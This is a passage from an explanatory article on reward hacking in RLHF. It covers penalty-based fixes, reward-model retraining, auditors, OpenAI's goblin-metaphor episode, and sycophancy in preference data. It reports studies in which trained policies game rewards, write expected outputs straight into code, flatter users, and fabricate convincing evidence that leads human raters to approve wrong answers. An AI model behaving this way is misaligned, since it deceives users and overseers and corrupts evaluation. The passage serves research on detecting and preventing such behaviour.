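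The outputs became visibly repetitive. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The policy's reasoning also changed, although the reward model did not score it. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the story prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

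A reward model that scores one story at a time cannot detect that the policy keeps writing about galactic empires, because any one of those stories may suit its prompt. Similarly, "Okay" is a natural way to begin a reply and becomes a fault only through repetition. In a further counselling experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies in the same conversation, and the reward model received the earlier replies when it scored each new one. Quality still fell as the reward model's scores rose.

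Baldo and colleagues measured quality with two benchmarks that use another language model as the judge. MindEval simulates ten-turn conversations with 50 patients and rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates 96 stories on 22 criteria and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
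| MindEval (counselling) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval (counselling) | Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench (stories) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| EQ-Bench (stories) | Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

About half of the fall in the counselling score came from one criterion, whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases and templates. Its score dropped from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 late in training, while the other four criteria fell by 0.12 to 0.25 each. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but the best policy trained on the reward model alone still scored lower than the final policy trained with penalties.

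### Deducting for exploits as they appear

The method with penalties, called *Dynalize*, works as follows.

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the latest outputs, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. Labels show which outputs scored above the average for their prompt, since training makes those more common.
2. GLM looks for faults in the high-scoring outputs and describes each one as a penalty that a judge could apply to a single output. The fault must appear under at least two prompts.
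3. GLM or a similar check then discards any penalty that overlaps with an active one. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model checks every new output against the whole list.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's score minus half a point for each penalty that applies.
6. A penalty leaves the list when no output at a given step triggers it.

In symbols, the reward at step *t* is

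$$r_t(x,y) = r_{RM}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where *B*ₜ is the current list, *h*ⱼ is 1 if penalty *j* applies and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. Suppose a reply that opens with "Okay" and asks two questions at once scores 1.5, while a plainer reply scores 1.2. With a penalty for each habit, the first reply is worth only 0.5, and training favours the plainer one.

A penalty has to be added before a habit becomes universal, because the policy learns from how each output's reward differs from the average of 16 outputs for the same prompt. If all 16 replies open with "Okay", each loses half a point and the differences stay the same. If only one reply doesn't open with "Okay", it gains 0.47 points relative to the average. In the actual run, "Okay" spread as fast as it had without Dynalize until a penalty for casual filler was added at step 47.

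The final policies wrote very differently. When one patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the policy trained on the reward model alone opened with "Okay", retold the patient's week and listed three exercises to choose from. The Dynalize policy asked what had happened as the irritation built up.

GLM 5.2 was also the benchmark judge, so Dynalize may have done well partly by removing what GLM rates poorly. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings showed an advantage for Dynalize at least as large as in GLM's. They report no such check for the stories, and no psychologists or readers compared the outputs of either task.

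Human comparisons matter here because some penalties are matters of taste. One of the 15 penalties for stories applies to endings that reveal a character's harmful act as secretly heroic, but the stories that won votes on Reddit often had an unexpected twist. Late in training, the reward model gave Dynalize's stories an average of 10.93 and the other policy's 12.19. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the higher-scoring story a 78% chance of winning a comparison. Baldo and colleagues attribute such high scores to exploits, but some of the gap could be real appeal that the penalties removed.

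Dynalize needs no new human labels, but the smaller model has to judge more than 100,000 outputs in a run. Dynalize also cannot prevent an exploit that has not yet appeared. GLM was still adding counselling penalties at step 187 of 200, although some repeated earlier ones. Five of the 20 penalties are for overlong explanations of why a symptom matters or how a technique works, so a reply could lose points several times for one such explanation.

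### A reward model retrained on known exploits

Dynalize leaves the reward model's errors in place and subtracts from its scores to compensate. Baldo and colleagues used Dynalize's list of exploits, which has thousands of examples, to test whether retraining the reward model could correct the errors. They tested this only for counselling.

The researchers selected replies from the outputs of earlier training that triggered no penalties and that the old reward model scored above the 75th percentile. They paired each with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty, and labelled the penalty-free reply as preferred. They then added these new pairs, about 15,000 in total, to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

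Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the test set, which went from 78.48% to 78.61%. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against the new reward model, its MindEval score rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, as before. When they ran Dynalize with the new reward model, GLM found 15 exploits, which they describe as mostly different from the original 20.

This is *displacement*, in which the policy moves to another exploit after developers correct the first. Many of the original penalties were for long-windedness, but the new list includes a penalty for replies such as "Night.", which end a conversation without warmth. Retraining on pairs that mostly penalized long replies may have made the reward model overvalue short ones.

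Calling the two lists "mostly different" also understates their overlap. At least six of the 15 new penalties closely resemble old ones, including one for asking several questions at once, which has the same name in both lists. Some known exploits therefore survived retraining. The differences between the lists can't all be due to the new reward model, because GLM is given a small random sample and writes its findings from scratch each time. In the experiment with several replies per conversation, GLM's list only partly matched the first, even though the reward model was the original one.

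A refresh with human raters might have done better. In this test the labels for the new pairs came from the penalties and the old reward model, not from psychologists, so retraining could reinforce any exploit missing from the list. Suppose the old model overrated both "Okay" and excessive praise, but GLM had identified only "Okay". Among replies without "Okay", those with excessive praise would be more likely to reach the top quarter of scores. The preferred replies would then contain more praise than the rejected ones, and retraining would make the reward model score praise even higher. A psychologist comparing the same replies could have marked them down for excessive praise.

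The pairs probably also lacked contrast. At 32 prompts per step, 200 steps use 6,400 prompts, fewer than the 10,000 in the dataset, so most prompts would have come up at most once. Both replies in a pair would then have come from the policy at the same stage of training, and both would have shown any habit that was universal by then.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once. In the AlpacaFarm simulation, several rounds of fresh labels reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, so an eventual decline in quality does not prove that a refresh failed. A refresh is better judged by how much it delays and raises the peak in quality. Baldo and colleagues report that the pattern was the same but do not give those figures. Their test is good evidence against relying on one round of machine-made corrections, and against using test accuracy to decide whether the corrections worked, but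 it is weak evidence about repeated human refreshes.

### Comparisons that expose the error

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports much better results from correcting a flawed reward. Its experiments used four simulated environments with hand-written initial reward functions. In one, a policy controls self-driving cars near a motorway junction and earns reward for the average speed of traffic. It learns to block the slip road, which keeps motorway traffic fast by stopping other cars from joining.

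The paper's method, *preference-based reward repair* (PBRR), keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction *g*. In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward. A simulated rater then compares its behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. PBRR then refits *g* to all the preferences collected so far. The traffic task used 361 comparisons per round.

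An ordinary preference loss leaves open how to correct a mistake. Suppose blocking the slip road earns 10 and the reference policy's driving earns 6, but the rater prefers the reference policy. Raising the 6 above 10 would fit that preference as well as lowering the 10 below 6. PBRR therefore minimises

$$L = L_{pref} + \lambda_1\, \underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\right] + \lambda_2\, \underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\text{preferred})^2\right]$$

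where *A* and *B* are the two behaviours in a pair, and "correctly" and "wrongly" refer to the original reward's ranking. The middle term discourages changes where the original reward was already right. The last term discourages raising the reward of the preferred behaviour, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other one.

Without these extra terms, the corrected reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did, and new policies performed worse and less consistently. A similar error could explain the curt replies in the counselling test, if retraining raised the value of short replies instead of only lowering the value of long ones. Dynalize avoids this error because it can only subtract from the reward.

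The repair also depended on which runs were compared. In a small grid world, the policy should water tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes all of them look watered and earns the written reward. Another repair method compared the policy's runs only with each other. Every run headed for the sprinkler, and raters preferred those that happened to pass more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for that route, so the policy kept going to the sprinkler. PBRR exposed the error by comparing these runs with those of a reference policy that watered three tomatoes.

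The reference policy does not have to perform well. PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, because the comparison only has to include different behaviour.

Displacement also occurs in PBRR, where it can be useful. In the paper's example, the hand-written reward ranks a bad option first and the best one second. One comparison with the reference policy lowers the bad option's reward, and the policy moves to the best one. If 20 bad options had ranked above the best one, the policy might have had to try each in turn. PBRR works well when a reward has only a few important errors, as the hand-written rewards in these tasks did. When the researchers started from a random neural network in the tomato task, the policy did not come close to the best possible performance. A reward model for stories or counselling is far better than random, but the 20 penalties from a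 single run suggest that it has many errors.

PBRR's preference labels also had an advantage over human ones, because a program generated them from the true reward. In the tomato task, performance fell when the researchers made the labels noisier, so that a pair the program had labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. Labels on stories and research ideas can be even noisier.

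### Searching for exploits in advance

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before training the policy they intend to use. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to find bad responses that a reward model overrates. To recognise bad responses without human labels, they used a second reward model. As long as the target's score was above a threshold, the searching policy earned

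$$R_{target}(x,y) - \lambda R_{second}(x,y)$$

with λ around 10. A response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21, whereas one that scores 1 with both earns −9. The search therefore favours responses on which the two models strongly disagree.

It found crude errors in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Four human annotators agreed that these responses were worse than the alternatives in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

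Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and one of these bad responses marked as rejected. They trained a new reward model and searched again. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded. In a test with a reward model trained on human preferences, policies improved on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, according to other models' scores. The whole procedure took three times as much computing.

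Bukharin's team and the team behind the counselling test both retrained on machine-labelled examples of exploits. Bukharin's labels were easier to get right, because gibberish is plainly worse than an ordinary answer, while a reply that opens with "Okay" may be good. The second reward model's scores also did not depend on the target's. Bukharin's team searched again after retraining, which let them correct new errors as well as the original ones.

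They also used a less demanding measure of success, which was how much longer training could continue. Their retrained reward model mainly delayed the decline and raised the best performance only slightly. Baldo and colleagues, by contrast, asked whether the decline still happened. Both results are consistent with retraining that postpones gaming without ending it.

This search is poorly suited to finding subtle exploits of taste. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any response that both reward models overrate. When they instead trained a policy for too long, it often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The exploits in counselling are more like those quirks than like missing punctuation.

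In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared retraining with a separate detector. They trained a "hacker" policy to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while a small network, the *auditor*, learned to recognise the hacker's exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score, and estimates the probability *A* that a response is genuinely good. The hacker also earns reward for evading the auditor, so both improve together.

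The team then trained an ordinary policy on the reward model's score multiplied by *A*^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, *A* averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a score of 10 would fall to 7.9 at the average for genuine responses and to 0.4 at the average for exploits.

For comparison, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the hacker's outputs and also tried Bukharin's method. The figures below are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The sycophancy test measures whether a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees. In the coding test, gaming includes writing the expected outputs directly into the program.

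| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gaming in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin's method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the hacker's outputs removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and nearly half of the increase in gaming. This looks much better than the counselling result, but the table covers only exploits that the researchers had chosen in advance, so a policy that replaced flattery with a new exploit would still look like a success on the sycophancy test. The retrained reward model also produced less helpful policies, which scored 70.4 for helpfulness, compared with 79.2 for the original and 78.6 with the auditor.

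Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor does better than retraining because retraining is a one-time fix that the policy can get around, whereas the auditor checks every response throughout training. But they freeze the auditor before training the final policy, so the combined score is also a fixed reward that a policy might learn to game. The auditor's advantage may come from information in the activations that the reward model's single score leaves out. Dynalize is the only one of these methods that keeps changing the reward while the final policy trains.

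Auditors also recognised some unfamiliar exploits better than others. Those trained on sycophancy or excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When either the training or the test domain was coding, the scores were only 0.55 to 0.62. An auditor trained on wordy counselling replies might therefore miss a very different exploit, such as the word "galactic". Training an auditor for stories would also be harder, because Beigi and colleagues checked their examples of good responses against task-specific measures, and fiction has no equivalent of a correct answer or a passing test.

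## The spread of goblin metaphors in ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began using goblins and gremlins in many of its metaphors, a habit similar to that of the experimental policy that put "galactic" into almost every story. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the habit to a reward for making one of ChatGPT's optional personalities playful. The case is a test of human feedback in a working product, since people noticed the goblins early but a later model inherited the habit anyway.

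### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words may still have been rare despite these increases, and OpenAI did not find the rise especially alarming.

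GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had launched by mid-March 2026, brought a bigger increase. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained of seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation. In one chat, the word appeared three times in four messages, including in "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI then found that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, described a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

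GPT-5.5 followed in April. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins became more common again. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, as reporting the pattern in its own traffic.

The habit may be older than GPT-5.1, as OpenAI acknowledges. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports goblins and gremlins in its author's chats from the time of GPT-4o. It suggests the habit may have come from Tumblr, a social network whose users often call themselves goblins and whose owner reportedly agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI train on its data. An earlier origin is plausible because reinforcement learning strengthens only what a policy already writes.

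### A reward that favoured creatures

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare *rollouts*, the outputs a policy writes during reinforcement learning. It compared rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

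This percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. An unbiased reward would favour creatures in about half the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. Assuming the datasets were independent, an unbiased reward would favour creatures in 16 or more of 21 only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

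The comparison does not prove that the word itself earned the extra points. Answers with goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and the reward could have favoured that liveliness. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same answer again would separate the two explanations. The policy would learn to mention goblins more often either way, because training makes the whole of a high-scoring output more probable. But if the reward favoured liveliness in general, stopping the policy from using goblins might lead it to another flourish. OpenAI did find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's other tics.

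OpenAI did not disclose how it built the reward. It might have fitted a reward model to raters' choices, or given an LLM judge a description of the personality. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the writer Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters had been very fond of such imagery and that training had overemphasised their feedback. OpenAI confirmed that a reward was responsible but did not mention raters. If a few raters caused the problem, labels from a wider group might correct it, but they would not help if the cause was an LLM judge that treated mentions of creatures as playfulness. The case is clear evidence that a policy can exploit a reward for style, but it does not establish that this reward was a model of human taste.

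### Transfer beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Suppose the share of answers with a goblin rose fivefold in both cases, from 2% to 10% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% elsewhere. A user without the Nerdy personality would still rarely see a goblin. But those users received 97.5% of all responses, so even at a low rate, their responses could contain a third of the mentions.

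Training a model under one prompt can change its answers under others, because the same parameters produce all of them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when this happens. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt for each training run, and then measured the share of answers that mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When they trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the share under that prompt was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts.

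The habit spread much further when the model had already learned it without any system prompt. The figures below are averages over three training prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Goblin rate under the specific prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under a specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

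Zhao and colleagues explain this with a *default persona*, the character a model has when nobody specifies one. This persona also influences the model's behaviour under other prompts, so the effects of training that changes it spread widely. The effects of training under a very different persona tend to stay with that persona. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, a habit was generally more confined to its training prompt when the model's internal activations under that prompt were further from those under the default persona. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

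This suggests how ChatGPT's habit could have grown from one release to the next. If later training put goblins into the default persona, further rewards for Nerdy answers could have spread them more widely than the earlier rewards did. But the experiment supports this account only indirectly, because it taught the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain the habit, by adding a KL penalty during training on changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt. When they trained one model under "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin rate under other prompts was 39.4% without the penalty and 4.5% with it, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. A developer would have to apply such a penalty before the default persona picked up the habit, because afterwards the penalty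 would help to preserve the habit.

### Goblins in later training data

The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on earlier model outputs, usually after selecting the better ones. According to OpenAI, this creates a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain goblins, and the model starts to mention goblins more often. Those outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI writes that reusing the outputs in preference data can have a similar effect.

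A small preference at the selection stage is enough to make goblins more common with each round of training. Suppose 2% of candidate outputs mention a goblin and each of these is twice as likely as any other output to enter the training set. Goblins then appear in 3.9% of the set. If the next model imitates the set exactly and developers select from its outputs in the same way, the share rises to 7.5%, and after another round to 14%. Without the preference, the share would stay at 2%.

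Once goblin metaphors are in the training examples, removing the reward for them no longer removes the habit, because the model learns it by imitating those examples. A later KL penalty can even preserve the habit if developers measure the penalty from a model that already uses goblin metaphors.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", but it reports no comparison with a model trained on data without them. It also doesn't state whether GPT-5.5 was trained with the Nerdy reward before staff removed it. GPT-5.5's use of these words could therefore have come from the reused examples, the reward or both.

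### Why tests missed what users saw

OpenAI contrasts the goblin metaphors with faults that show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden change in a training metric. An answer can contain a goblin metaphor and still be correct. A single "little goblin" could even be charming, so a rater comparing two answers may have no reason to mark it down. The metaphors become annoying when they recur across answers, which a test that grades each answer separately cannot detect.

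A direct search for the habit can miss it too. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports about an hour of tests that put short questions to five GPT models, asking each model each question ten times per setting. In the tests without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked to name a creature beginning with G. When asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins, and the other four models mentioned them in only two of 40 answers. *Goblin Mode* presents the results as evidence against an origin in RLHF, but OpenAI's later explanation pointed to a reward used in reinforcement learning.

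Ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If one answer in a hundred contains a goblin, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. The questions were also unlikely to prompt metaphors, whereas users saw goblins in ordinary explanations, often several times in one conversation. Developers could catch such a habit without suspecting goblins in advance by comparing how often every word appears in large samples from successive models. OpenAI counted "goblin" in November only because a staff member had already noticed it.

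Reports from people were therefore essential, but users could see only the word, not the reward scores or the training data. However many people complained, OpenAI would still have needed to break down the word's use by personality to connect the habit with Nerdy, and to compare rollouts to find the reward behind it.

### Fixes that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI decided to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March, about four months after the first measurement in November. It does not say when it identified the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. To keep an exploit out of the next model, developers have to notice it, find its cause, and correct both the reward and the training data before that model learns from them. That deadline falls well before the model's release, and can be earlier still if developers reuse old outputs. Faster labelling alone would not have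 been enough, because in November OpenAI already had the complaint and the word count but did not know the cause.

Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's answers, but the drop is weak evidence that the model itself had changed. Nerdy responses contained two thirds of the mentions, so moving Nerdy users to other personalities would have cut the total by about that much even if the model stayed the same.

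OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes address both causes it had identified, though OpenAI does not report a refresh with new human judgements. Filtering by word can also remove legitimate uses, such as a story about goblins, and it misses any tic whose words are not on the list.

Neither change came in time for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts that when the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, he got something closer to a goblin. OpenAI had dealt with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 by going back to the previous model, but that could not solve this problem because GPT-5.4 used goblin metaphors too.

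Instead, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (quoted in Willison, 28 April 2026). The instruction appears twice in more than 3,500 words of guidance, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban for users who enjoy the goblins.

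An instruction can suppress a trained habit without erasing it. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of them, while the original model with the same prompt accepted none. The Codex instruction also applied only to Codex, so it didn't change GPT-5.5's behaviour in other products.

On 5 May, six days after OpenAI published its explanation, TidBITS reported that goblins had suddenly appeared throughout a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation. One line described file conversion as "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer then added "don't mention goblins!" to the personal instructions that ChatGPT receives. This is one person's conversation, and the report does not name the model, but it shows that the metaphors still appeared after the first fixes. Testing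 whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked would require mention rates from a model trained entirely after those changes, and OpenAI's account does not include any.

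## When the human raters are what gets gamed

Users came to dislike ChatGPT's goblins after seeing enough of them, so their complaints pointed to a real fault. Other exploits fool the human raters, and collecting new feedback then adds the raters' mistaken approval to the training data.

Gao and colleagues distinguish *label error*, a mismatch between the labels and what people want, from *prediction error*, a mismatch between the reward model's scores and the labels. Their example of label error is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, and raters believed it was.

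Fresh labels from the same raters reduce the model's error in predicting their judgements, but not the errors in the judgements themselves. Researchers can count the wrong labels when a question has a known answer. A story has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent to a wrong label is a verdict the same reader would withdraw after more time or more reading. Most measurements of label error therefore come from factual questions and programming.

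### How a refresh can strengthen an exploit

*Sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear, makes a simple example. Users state a false belief, and the policy's replies either agree with it or correct it but are otherwise equally good. Let *p* be the share of replies that agree, and *q* the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the agreeing reply. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry model then scores agreeing replies log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when developers optimise against such a score. In this example, with a KL penalty of strength τ, the new share *p*′ satisfies

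$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time and τ is 0.5, each round of optimisation multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 2.25. This example assumes that the first reward model missed this preference and scored both kinds of reply equally, so the share of agreeing replies stayed at 10%. The first refresh corrects that error, and optimisation then starts to raise the share. In the table, developers optimise after each refresh and measure the KL penalty from the latest policy.

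| Refreshes so far | Agreeing replies if raters prefer them 60% of the time | Agreeing replies if raters prefer them 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 74% | 2% |

In the middle column, the reward model predicts the raters correctly after every refresh, and a test on held-out labels would confirm this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that such a test cannot reveal a bias if the held-out labels come from the same raters. The exploit also increases the number of comparisons that bear on the raters' mistaken preference. When 10% of replies agree, 18% of random pairs contain one reply that agrees and one that doesn't. When 36% agree, 46% of pairs do, so the refitted model learns the mistaken preference more precisely.

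Measuring the penalty from the original policy would keep the share at 20%, no matter how many refreshes followed. This is another reason to restart the policy each round, as was done in the most successful runs in the AlpacaFarm simulation. Doing so limits the damage but doesn't correct the labels.

A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee this growth. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, whether agreement grows depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, so one strong preference for a correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. If raters prefer an agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, brilliant correction only 2% of the time, the average is slightly negative and agreement becomes rarer.

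They then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-*n* selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. But the test used reward models rather than people, so it cannot show how much of the bias came from the raters' labels and how much from fitting the models to those labels.

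### Agreement in preference data

The best-known evidence about human preference labels comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness, by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Crowdworkers were also more likely to choose a truthful reply, and no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

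In a second test, crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who believed something false. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user, and the team had used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

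So for most of these misconceptions, more labels would have pushed a reward model towards the truth, but the hardest ones are worrying. When the team used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a sycophantic policy, about 75% of the chosen replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. The figure was about 25% with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

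Agreeing with a user is often right, but the regression did not separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) drew that distinction in three sets of human preferences. A language model graded how valid each user's claim was and how far each reply agreed with it. Its grades matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

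| Preference data | Who judged | Gap over all claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

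Most of the positive gaps in Anthropic's data and in Community Alignment came where agreeing was reasonable, which weakens the claim that raters everywhere teach models to flatter. In Chatbot Arena, though, people favoured agreement most strongly on claims that needed correcting, and the overall gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points when the stakes were high.

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 60% preference in the worked example is therefore plausible, although these figures include cases where agreeing with the user was warranted. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference. Even so, developers who updated a reward model with Arena votes could strengthen a fault that Community Alignment's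 annotators would have penalised.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that accurate labels can also mislead a reward model. If a dataset contains many valid claims, raters rightly reward agreement with them, and the model may learn that agreement is good in general. This is a prediction error, and better coverage of false claims in the dataset could correct it.

### Answers that became harder to check

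Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether training a model with RLHF makes people worse at judging its output. They tested open models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, it wrote a program for a competition-style problem.

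For the questions, the team ran RLHF with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output was produced before or after training. The study took 150 hours of their time.

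| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

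After training, the outputs were barely more often correct, but raters approved more of them. Lack of effort does not explain the raters' errors, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained policies fabricated more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that failed the official tests but passed all the tests that raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy's mistakes misled people far less.

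An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so a refresh that used those labels would have taught the reward model to prefer wrong answers. Wen and colleagues did not run such a refresh; this is an inference directly from how a reward model learns.

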